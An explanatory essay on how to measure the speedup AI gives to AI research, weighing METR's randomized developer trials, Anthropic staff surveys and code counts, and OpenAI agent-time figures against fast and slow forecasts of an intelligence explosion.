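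Someone can expect small gains in this period and still forecast a large acceleration later. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt gave only a 15 per cent chance that AI able to complete eight-hour tasks somewhat reliably would more than double the pace of AI progress, but he expected more capable AI to speed it up massively. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* likewise places the large jump after full automation, when software progress would become 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Almost any uplift measured before full automation would be compatible with that forecast.

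### Did fast forecasters invent the excuse afterwards?

The fast forecasters' main claim, that their forecast allowed for small early gains, predates the disappointing trial results, so it wasn't devised to explain them. In late 2024, four researchers at leading AI companies told AI 2027's forecasters that AI was speeding up their companies' research by 1.1 to 1.2 times. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland published their estimate that a hundredfold speedup in coding would make research only about five times faster, along with their answer to the objection from Amdahl's law. METR published its trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, in July 2025.

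The suspicion has more merit for later revisions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and found uplift behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of early-2025 uplift. Critics complain about this kind of move, where a forecaster lowers the starting point after a disappointing trial but still expects a takeoff. But the project acknowledged the miss, and its forecast changed. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old model did, and about two of those years came from expecting less help from AI along the way. The project attributed most of the overall change to better modelling and less of it to new data.

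Lifland and Jurkovic's original calculations contained an error. They meant to interpolate the *gain* from AI (the multiplier minus 1) between the present and the superhuman coder, but their code interpolated the whole multiplier. In their example, which starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5, the halfway value should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. One of the models behind the fast forecast therefore used larger intermediate speedups than they intended, which made its median date for a superhuman coder about nine months earlier. They disclosed the error in December 2025, after the trial, but anyone can check the arithmetic, and the written forecasts of 1.5 and 1.9 are much nearer to the corrected curve.

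AI 2027 makes a testable forecast, that OpenBrain would triple its rate of algorithmic progress by January 2027. Measured speedups near 1.2x that winter would count heavily against its timetable. They would count much less against the idea that an abrupt acceleration will come later, though that idea is hard to test without a date.

### When the high figures arrived

In November 2025, after releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that staff who used it heavily estimated their own uplift at a median of 2x and a mean above 3x. Hjalmar Wijk, an AI researcher, said that, taken at face value, these figures would mean even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress, but he suspected they were inflated.

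Wijk gave two examples of such scenarios, AI 2027 and one from Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which worked out what Anthropic's prediction would involve and explained why it was unlikely to come true. In March 2025 Anthropic had told the White House science office that it expected AI at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

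Whether the figures were ahead of AI 2027 depends on what "twice as productive" meant. If all of Anthropic's research labour went twice as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 1.46 times as fast by Redwood's formula, compared with 1.30 in the scenario for that December. That would put Anthropic a few months ahead of schedule. If only coding went twice as fast, and coding was half of the work, research labour would be 1.33 times as fast and algorithmic progress about 1.17 times as fast, which is behind schedule. The AI Futures Project interpreted a survey median of 2 from Anthropic's technical staff in the second way, as a coding speedup that implied a much smaller speedup for research as a whole.

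Few people claimed that Wijk's comparison confirmed AI 2027, and that caution was right because staff estimates are poor measurements. But a reader who counts a disappointing trial against fast forecasts also has to count an impressive figure in their favour, weighting each by its reliability.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers, close to real ones, to show how far a measurement should move a forecast. It compares two forecasts of the progress multiplier for AI capabilities as a whole in late 2026. The fast forecast has a median of 1.6, which is what AI 2027's figure of 1.9 becomes if algorithms drive two thirds of progress. The slow forecast has a median of 1.3.

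Both predictions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the multiplier follows a bell curve. This suits ratios because a forecast is then as likely to be too high by a factor of 1.5 as too low by the same factor. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.35 in natural logarithms, and the measurement adds an error of 0.25. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, centred on 2 with plausible values from 1.3 to 3, has about that much error if its range covers 90 per cent of the probability. If the forecast and measurement errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 0.43.

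On the fast view, about two thirds of readings should then fall between 1.04 and 2.5, and on the slow view between 0.85 and 2.0. Most of the two ranges overlap. For a reading *x*, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow is:

ratio = exp[(ln 1.6 − ln 1.3) × (ln x − m) / 0.43²]

Here *m* is the average of ln 1.6 and ln 1.3, so the ratio equals 1 when *x* is about 1.44. The odds someone should give the fast view after the measurement are their earlier odds multiplied by this ratio.

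| Reading | Likelihood ratio, fast to slow | Belief in the fast view, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 0.81 | 45% |
| 1.44 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2.0 | 1.44 | 59% |
| 3.0 | 2.28 | 69% |

A reading of 1.2 lowers an undecided person's probability for the fast view from 50 to 45 per cent, so low uplift is weak evidence against that view. A reading of 2.0, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, raises it from 50 to 59 per cent, assuming that AI caused the whole doubling. The high reading is somewhat stronger evidence because it is further from 1.44, but it is far from decisive. It would move someone who began at 20 per cent to about 27, and someone who began at 80 to about 85, so the two would still disagree.

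Better measurement would help only slightly. If so many independent studies found 1.2 that no measurement error was left, the combined spread would fall only from 0.43 to 0.35, and the undecided person would end at 42 per cent instead of 45. The remaining spread comes from the forecasts. As long as people on each side would have been unsurprised by anything from about 1 to 2, no trial result in that range can settle which side is right.

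Choosing the wrong quantity can reverse the direction of the evidence. Kwa (2026) argued in July, though colleagues at METR disagreed, that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He based this on the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Converted with Redwood's constants, an uplift of exactly 2 is a progress multiplier of about 1.3, which is the slow view's median and would lower belief in the fast view to 47 per cent. Without the conversion, it would look like the high reading in the table. Kwa's figure is a minimum, so the true uplift could be well above 2.

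### What would make the same numbers strong evidence

The evidence is weak because the medians of the fast and slow forecasts are close together and the spreads are wide. If the fast view had predicted a multiplier of 5 by now, with the same spread, a reading of 1.2 would be about 240 times more probable on the slow view, and belief in the fast view would drop from 50 per cent to below 1 per cent. Even a reading of 2.0 would reduce it to about 15 per cent. Anyone who did expect a fivefold speedup by 2026 has been proved wrong, and citing Amdahl's law now would be an attempt to save the forecast after it had failed.

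Narrower forecasts would also make a measurement more informative. If each side had forecast a range within about 10 per cent of its median, and the measurement were equally precise, a reading of 1.2 would cut belief in the fast view to 13 per cent, even with the medians still at 1.6 and 1.3. But nobody understands AI research well enough to justify forecasts that narrow. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own methods gave estimates for one later milestone that differed by a factor of sixteen.

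The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model can be used to check whether the invented numbers make the link between early and late speedups too weak. In 17 per cent of its simulations, takeoff is of the steepest kind, with improvements in research taste feeding on themselves at least as strongly as in AI 2027. The share rises to 35 per cent among simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, partly because some assumptions strengthen the effect of automation both before and after that milestone. A superhuman coder in 2027 would be a far more dramatic observation than an uplift of 2, yet in this model it only doubles the chance of the steepest kind of takeoff. When the model came out, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more.

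Measured uplift has a larger effect on forecasts of *when* coding will be automated. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project extrapolated the gain from AI in coding (uplift minus 1). Kokotajlo's median estimates were that coders at AI companies were working twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If the true uplift was 1.5, full automation would come five months later, and if it was 1.2, about a year later. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, citing a METR study that had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2.

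An error in the growth rate would matter more. If the gain doubles every ten months instead of every five, the wait goes from 21 months to 42. The project estimated the growth rate largely from two surveys of Anthropic's staff taken seven months apart, adjusted for bias and for an unusually strong model in the second. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already shortened its forecasts based on other measures. AI agents were improving at coding faster than expected, judging by the length of the tasks they could complete and how quickly people were buying the agents.

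## What the randomized trials measured

In a randomized trial, chance decides which tasks or people get help from AI. Any difference between the groups then comes from the AI or from luck, and luck matters less as the groups get larger. METR has run three such trials on software and research work: one in early 2025, one that began in August 2025, and a pilot reported in November 2026. It changed the people, tasks, tools and comparison across the trials, so the three results can't be read as a trend.

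METR reported the first two results as changes in the time a task takes. Taking 20 per cent less time is an uplift of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and an uplift below 1 is a slowdown.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and propose changes to). They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

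Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on that job. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including any corrections that other contributors asked for when reviewing the code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

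Because the developers listed the jobs before random assignment, producing more code for the same job could not by itself improve the result for AI. Developers wrote 47 per cent more lines per forecast hour on the jobs where they could use AI, so measuring productivity in lines would have shown a large gain. Earlier field studies that counted lines of code, saved changes or submitted changes had reported increases of 14 to 51 per cent.

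The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. The AI-allowed jobs took 19 per cent longer, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 2 to 39 per cent. The uplift was therefore 0.84, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.98. The raw averages differed by 34 per cent, but the AI-allowed jobs were by chance slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts.

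Almost everyone had expected the opposite.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

The developers hardly changed their minds after doing the work. They thought AI had given them an uplift of 1.25 when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Their forecasts of how long jobs would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. They were wrong about what AI contributed, which is harder to judge because someone who finishes a job with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Some also said using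 AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

This gap is a reason to distrust any self-reported uplift figure, including those from staff surveys at AI labs. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR drew on its earlier research on this problem to criticise Anthropic's use of one such survey. But dividing every self-reported figure by 1.5 would be a mistake, because that ratio comes from 16 people using one generation of tools, and nobody knows whether it holds for people who have since spent a year or more working with better ones.

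### Why AI slowed them down

The screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it produced.

Becker and colleagues examined twenty possible explanations and found support for five: the developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, it lacked unwritten knowledge about each project, and the developers were too optimistic about it. Their optimism matters because the rules let them ignore AI whenever they expected it not to help. A developer who could correctly judge when AI would help would have lost very little time from being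 allowed to use it.

The most common objection to the result is that the developers lacked experience with Cursor, which only 44 per cent of them had used before. The programmer Simon Willison argued that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than people expect, and pointed out that the one developer with more than fifty hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before, and no clear improvement over the first thirty to fifty hours of use. These findings count against a short learning curve but leave open a long one, for which the only evidence is a single developer.

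METR's own interval covers only chance variation among the developers and tasks in its trial, not how much they differ from other developers and tasks. An outside reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimates how much the result might change if the trial were repeated under different conditions. This can't be estimated from a single trial, so the reanalysis uses the typical variation between trials in collections of medical and economic studies. It puts the probability that the average effect is a slowdown at only 66 to 79 per cent. A repeat could find anything from 55 per cent less time to 193 per cent more, or an uplift between 2.2 and 0.34. The width of that range depends mostly on this borrowed variation, and drug trials may be a poor guide to coding tools.

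The trial's measurement of AI tools is now out of date. The models are many generations old, and the paper said that better ones might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects. Its finding about people's judgement of their own speed depends less directly on the model.

### The second trial and the people who stayed out

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, using the latest tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR used the coin toss as before but paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

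Returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. That is an uplift of 1.22, with a range of 0.92 to 1.61. New developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, which is an uplift of 1.04, with a range of 0.92 to 1.18. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is based on these two uplifts, with the first rounded to 1.2. The range for returning developers includes both no speedup and the 1.6-fold labour speedup that *AI 2027* implied for December 2025, so even a flawless trial of this size could not have distinguished between them.

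The change since the first trial is somewhat clearer than either new estimate. Going from 0.84 to 1.22 is a 1.45-fold improvement. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the interval for that improvement runs from about 1.05 to 2.0, so it excludes the possibility of no change. The comparison is loose, though, because the first figure covers all 16 original developers and the second covers only the ten who agreed to return.

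METR nevertheless described the data as an unreliable signal, mostly because of selection effects, which are distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and many of those who felt most strongly did not take part. One developer from the first trial was torn between wanting to help and not wanting to give up AI. If the developers who refuse are also the ones AI helps most, the measured uplift is too low.

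The pay cut biases the result in the same direction, because some people who would work without AI for $150 an hour will refuse to do it for $50. The rise in refusals would otherwise be useful evidence, but METR can't tell how much of it came from better tools and how much from lower pay.

The developers who took part also chose which tasks to submit. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take twenty hours by hand.

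A few withheld tasks like that can make the measured uplift much lower than the true uplift. Suppose the submitted tasks take 4 per cent less time with AI, as they did for the new developers, and the withheld ones go ten times faster. The true uplift is 1.14 if the withheld tasks would take up a tenth of the developers' hours without AI, and 1.42 if they would take up three tenths. METR would measure 1.04 in both cases.

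METR mentioned several smaller problems, not all of which lower the estimate. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to abandon the slowest tasks, the recorded times without AI are too short and the uplift looks smaller than it is.

Running several AI agents at once could distort the estimate in either direction, because a developer may work on something else while an agent runs. If a task takes two hours but needs only twenty minutes of the developer's attention, reporting two hours makes AI look slower than it is, while reporting twenty minutes makes it look too fast if the developer forgets to count the time lost switching between tasks.

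Changes in what people choose to work on can make AI look more useful than it is. Some developers said they had moved towards tasks that suit AI, but the hours saved on such tasks may be worth little. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but isn't very important to the project. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026) therefore distinguishes three measures that can differ greatly: uplift on the tasks people used to do, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work.

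METR thought that its estimates were probably too low and that developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It noted that selection seemed to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how much it could bias the estimates. But the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI, who may be the most similar to the staff of an AI lab.

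### Would the missing tasks have gone faster?

Selection may not have lowered the estimate. People stayed out, or held tasks back, because they expected AI to help a lot, but developers' expectations in the first trial were badly wrong. If expected gains are unrelated to real ones, leaving out those people and tasks doesn't bias the result.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to check whether developers' predictions were related to the measured speedups. AI gave a speedup of 6 per cent across the whole sample. The speedup was 12 per cent on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the others. So the developers' predictions seem to have been somewhat informative, although even the tasks they were most hopeful about went only slightly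 faster.

The effect also varied between developers. The largest individual speedup was 25 per cent, in a model that estimates a separate effect for each developer but pulls noisy results towards the average.

TFD then adjusted roughly for the missing tasks and developers. It assumed that selection had removed half of them and that this half resembled the high end of what METR had observed, which gave an overall speedup of 20 per cent. TFD chose values that would favour a large effect, including the one-hour cut-off, and gave no margin of error, so the figure is an illustration rather than a best guess.

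The disagreement is about what the missing tasks were like. If they resembled the observed tasks that AI sped up most, selection hides a moderate speedup, and the true uplift in late 2025 was perhaps a factor of 1.2 or 1.25. A much larger uplift would require missing tasks of a kind that barely appears in the data, such as twenty-hour jobs that AI finishes in two hours. No reanalysis can rule that out, because developers who had such jobs kept them out of the trial.

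### Comparing two models instead

In July 2026 METR wrote that it is very difficult to run an experiment that accurately compares researchers with and without AI. It had considered several fixes in its February post. It could run shorter, more intensive trials and pay participants more. It could have each person use AI for every task or for none, which would stop them withholding particular tasks, but developers who are reluctant to do a few tasks without AI will be even more reluctant to do a whole study without it. It could also give everyone the same task, which removes the choice of tasks but still requires some people to work without AI.

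*We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests replacing the control group, which works without AI, with an estimate of how long the work would take without it. For example, a simple JavaScript interpreter might have taken someone in 2022 about eighty hours without AI. Researchers would time people building one with the latest tools and compare the result with that estimate. Testing each new model on fifty tasks that take about an hour each with AI might cost $10,000, or perhaps ten times that with experts in a field such as AI research. The method is cheap and measures total uplift, but any error in the estimate changes the result proportionally. If the interpreter would really have taken forty hours without AI, the true uplift is half the reported one.

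Another proposal, *Cyborg evals*, compares people using the current generation of AI with people using the next one, rather than with people working unaided. METR's third experiment, a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), took this form. It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants all had the same task, with eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run as fast as possible.

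METR then found that people using the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in the full eight. Dividing 8 by 4.4 gives a speedup of 1.8.

This design removes the main causes of the second trial's problems. Participants never have to work without AI, so AI enthusiasts have less reason to stay away. METR sets the task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that AI does best. The outcome is a running time, which a computer can measure, so there is less room for disputes about quality.

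METR measured only the ratio of the uplift with Fable 5 to the uplift with Opus 4.6, which was 1.8. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times faster at this task than they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times faster. If Opus 4.6 made them 3 times faster, Fable 5 makes them 5.4 times faster.

The unknown starting point also affects how much the new model speeds up someone's whole job. Take the researcher who used to spend half of a 40-hour week on coding. If Opus 4.6 gave no help with coding, a model that made coding 1.8 times faster would cut the week's work from 40 hours to 31, a speedup of 29 per cent. If Opus 4.6 already made coding three times faster, the new model would cut the week's work from 26.7 hours to 23.7, a speedup of only 13 per cent.

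The ratio also depends on which result counts as the finish. Early improvements to a slow script usually come more easily than later ones. If the Opus 4.6 group had stopped making progress after five hours, its eight-hour result would be the same as its five-hour result, and the speedup would be only 1.14 (5 hours divided by 4.4). If the Fable 5 group went on to reach speeds that the other group never would have, no ratio of hours could express that advantage. The experimenters also chose only one task, which is little evidence of how the ratio varies across research work.

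METR could repeat the exercise with each new model and multiply the ratios to see how fast uplift is growing. The errors would accumulate, though, and METR would still need to compare at least one of the models with unaided work to know the total uplift.

### When developers lost the newer model

An accidental experiment that year had a very different result. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to an older model, usually Opus 4.8, until 1 July. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written trade article, summarises a paper on the episode by Yining Hua of Harvard. The paper found that losing Fable 5 barely changed the rate at which developers got their work merged (accepted into a project's shared code). Five model upgrades during 2026 also had no reliable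 effect on that rate, but starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

Both findings can be right. Opus 4.8 was a later model than the Opus 4.6 in METR's pilot, so the developers had less to lose. The interruption was short, and they may have had enough work already under way to last through it. Code also usually needs another person's review before it is merged, so review may already have been the bottleneck. METR's pilot didn't have this bottleneck, because each participant's result counted as soon as the script ran faster.

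### A checklist for reading a trial

Five things about a trial determine what its result can be used for.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Pilot, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | 16 experts on their own projects | 57 open-source developers willing to do some work without AI | People assigned to one of two models |
| Which tasks? | Their own, up to about two hours each | Their own, except those they held back | One: making a fine-tuning script faster |
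| Which tools? | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Late-2025 tools, including coding agents | Fable 5 against Opus 4.6 |
| What counts as done? | The developer's job, including corrections after review | The developer's task, with quality sometimes differing with and without AI | Matching the older model's eight-hour result |
| Which quantity? | Task speedup over no AI | Task speedup over no AI | Task speedup over an older model |

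Readers tend to overlook how a trial defines a finished task, though the definition can change the result a great deal. In March 2026 METR examined AI-written code that had passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of it. A trial that stopped timing when the tests passed would have credited AI with finishing work that somebody still had to fix.

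The last row matters most for arguments about acceleration, because all three experiments measured only task speedup. None measured a researcher's uplift across a whole job, the speedup of a lab's total labour, or the progress multiplier. If the researcher who spends half the week coding gets the returning developers' speedup of 1.22 on that work, their overall uplift is only 1.10.

### What happens near full automation

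Even a perfect measurement of task speedup would be a poor guide to the pace of research at a lab that had automated nearly all of its work. The trials measure how long people take to do tasks with AI. As AI takes over a task, the person's time on it approaches zero and the measured speedup grows without limit. Someone who spends five minutes giving instructions for a task that used to take twenty hours has a task speedup of 240. But by Amdahl's law, the overall pace of research then depends on the tasks that are still slow.

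Those tasks are hard to test in a trial. METR needed either many short jobs or a single job with a clear score. Researchers may not learn whether they chose the right line of research, or the right experiment to give a month of a lab's computing power, until long after an eight-hour session has ended. The first trial covered only the programming part of the developers' jobs.

The trials also leave out most of the feedback loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort unless computing power limits it, and more effort produces better AI. Timing people on coding tasks gives partial information about the first step and none about the other two, because the participants weren't sharing a lab's limited supply of chips and nobody used their output to build a better model.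 Forecasters who expect fast acceleration disagree with those who expect slow acceleration mainly about those later steps and about the tasks AI has yet to take over.

*Cyborg evals* proposes a variation that would come closer, comparing an AI working alone against the same AI working with a person. If the person adds nothing, AI has fully automated that task. Repeating the comparison across many kinds of research work, including choosing experiments, would show which bottleneck tasks remain and how quickly AI is automating them. It would still not show how much faster a lab could go once AI had automated them all.

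## How to read the labs' own productivity figures

METR's trials mostly left out the staff of leading AI companies doing their ordinary work, whose speed matters most to this question. Outsiders depend on what the companies publish about these staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have polled staff, counted lines of code and hours of agent running time, and estimated how often agents finish their assigned tasks. Many of the results, such as four times the output or eight times the code, sound much larger than anything from a trial. Converting any of them into an uplift for the whole job requires assumptions, which often affect the estimate more than the reported figure does.

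### What staff estimate

In the November 2025 survey of Anthropic staff who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily, the median uplift was 2 but the mean was above 3, so some people must have given much higher answers. For example, nine answers of 2 and one of 13 would give a mean of 3.1. Neither figure describes the whole company, because the heaviest users are probably the people AI helps most.

In March 2026, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams answered a poll about a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This condition excludes tools and clean-up jobs that nobody would have done by hand, which removes one common source of exaggeration. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought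 the question through, and developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI's help by a factor of about 1.5.

METR criticized a different Anthropic staff survey, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to help argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the survey was little evidence either way. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It added that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

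Anthropic has cited staff opinion both to show that AI helps its researchers a great deal and to show that a model was not yet dangerous. Someone who discounts staff surveys as evidence of a large uplift should also discount them as reassurance.

Even an accurate fourfold productivity figure would be weak evidence of how AI research will accelerate. Under Redwood Research's conversion, it means AI progress is about 1.75 times faster. In the earlier worked example, which used invented fast and slow forecasts for late 2026, measuring a speedup of 1.75 times raises an undecided person's belief in the fast forecast from 50 to 55 per cent.

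### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's best-known activity figure is the amount of code its staff merge. Lines of code merged per person per day were flat from 2021 to 2024. They rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the merged code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality.

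Kwa's argument that the figure nevertheless implies an uplift above 2, published among METR's *Notes*, depends on four main assumptions:

- A new line of code is worth as much as an old one.
- Before AI, coding took about half of a researcher's time.
- AI has not sped up anything except coding.
- Researchers divide their time in whatever way gets the most research done.

The simplest case is an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Research output is then the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of everything else. With eight times the code and no change in the rest, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

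Nobody knows the true elasticity, so Kwa tried others. How much code someone produces depends on how fast they code and how long they spend doing it. If they divide their time well, the increase in code, *C*, is:

C = s^σ × S^(1−σ)

As before, *s* is the speedup on coding and *S* is the uplift across the whole job. The earlier substitution formula also links *s* and *S*, so setting C to 8 determines both for any given elasticity.

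| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Hours spent coding in a 40-hour week | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 33 | 2.9 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects cancel. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, an eightfold increase in code implies that AI made coding enormously faster, which would free most of the hours people spent on it. If extra code is a good substitute, a much smaller speedup explains the same increase, but each additional line is worth more. The effects cancel most closely when code has increased by a factor of about e², or 7.4, so it is partly luck that the method suits Anthropic's figure so well.

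The result is more sensitive to how much of researchers' time went to coding before AI. At an elasticity of 1, eight times the code gives an uplift of 2 if coding took a third of their time, and less if it took a smaller share.

### Is the extra code worth anything?

AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed jobs both with and without AI allowed. Their jobs with AI allowed had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing an eightfold increase in lines by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much real code, which implies an uplift of 2.1 at an elasticity of 1. Dividing by 2.57 instead lowers the uplift to about 1.8.

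Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, and code output then more than tripled in two quarters without the newer models becoming noticeably wordier. But even concise code can be nearly useless, and people now build dashboards, extra tests and small conveniences because they take almost no effort. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, suggested that AI might be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of the code has very little value. Those estimates would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.6.

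Kwa's model already accounts for some of this, because in it extra code is worth less the more there is. It doesn't account for people writing more code than is worth their time, which they might do because working with agents is fun or because managers can easily see merged code. Some of the code also goes into products such as Claude Code. Writing it may be a sensible use of staff time without advancing AI research.

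Another objection is that the rest of a researcher's job may be a strict bottleneck (an elasticity of 0). In that case, even instant coding could at most double the researcher's other work, and the amount of useful code could at most double with it. Kwa takes the eightfold rise in code as evidence that the bottleneck isn't strict. Someone confident that it is strict can instead conclude that at least three quarters of the code adds nothing, researchers are using their time badly, and uplift is at most 2.

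Records of how researchers spend their weeks would narrow this disagreement. If Anthropic's staff still code for about twenty hours a week and use those hours well, the elasticity is near 1. If they code for seven, it is closer to 0.5. Kwa thinks they code for more than seven hours and that the coding speedup is below 23, which would put the elasticity above 0.5.

Assuming that AI speeds up only coding lowers the estimate, since AI also helps people search for information, interpret results and write. Kwa weighs all of this and arrives at a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift. With Redwood's constants, that makes AI progress as a whole about 1.44 times faster. In the worked example, the fast and slow forecasts are equally probable at this reading, so it would not move an undecided person toward either one.

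### Checking the fourfold claim against the code

If Anthropic's research staff had really become four times faster at everything, the lab would be making about 21 months of progress a year. Outsiders could not have seen this in the spring of 2026, because three months at that pace would yield only about two extra months of progress. A change in working speed should appear much sooner in merged code.

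In the quarter when Anthropic ran the poll, its staff merged 5.8 times as much code as in 2021–2024. If the elasticity is 1 and coding is half of the job, staff would have to merge sixteen times as much code to get a fourfold uplift from faster coding alone. With 5.8 times as much, a fourfold uplift would also require them to do 2.8 times as much of everything else, including choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

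Anthropic's own description makes this unlikely. That April, the company wrote in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Mythos Preview that AI was well short of causing a sustained doubling in the company's pace of progress, and that it was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

A weaker reading of the poll fits better. Respondents may have meant that AI was worth having four times as many colleagues, which under the AI Futures Project's square-root rule is equivalent to the same people working twice as fast. Faster coding alone could produce that twofold uplift if people wrote four times as much code, a level Anthropic had already passed. On this reading, AI progress would be about 1.3 times faster, which is easier to describe as well short of a doubling.

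### Agent-workdays and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, concentrates on what agents do. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than humans worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a news summary of it, gives an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day in October.

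These figures count agents' running time, including time used by helper agents that other agents start. An agent might spend an hour on something a person would do in five minutes, or finish a day's work in a few minutes. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a colleague's, 3.1 agent-workdays would make a lab equivalent to one with 4.1 times the staff. By the square-root rule, that would be equivalent to the same staff working about twice as fast. If an hour of agent time were worth a tenth as much, the gain would be about 14 per cent. The figure could therefore overstate or understate uplift, depending on how good the agents' work is.

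Running time can also rise while usefulness stays the same. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the median researcher's daily use in October at $2,400, up 62 per cent in a month. But this figure is based on the prices OpenAI charges customers, and OpenAI noted that it also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models or the agents behave differently.

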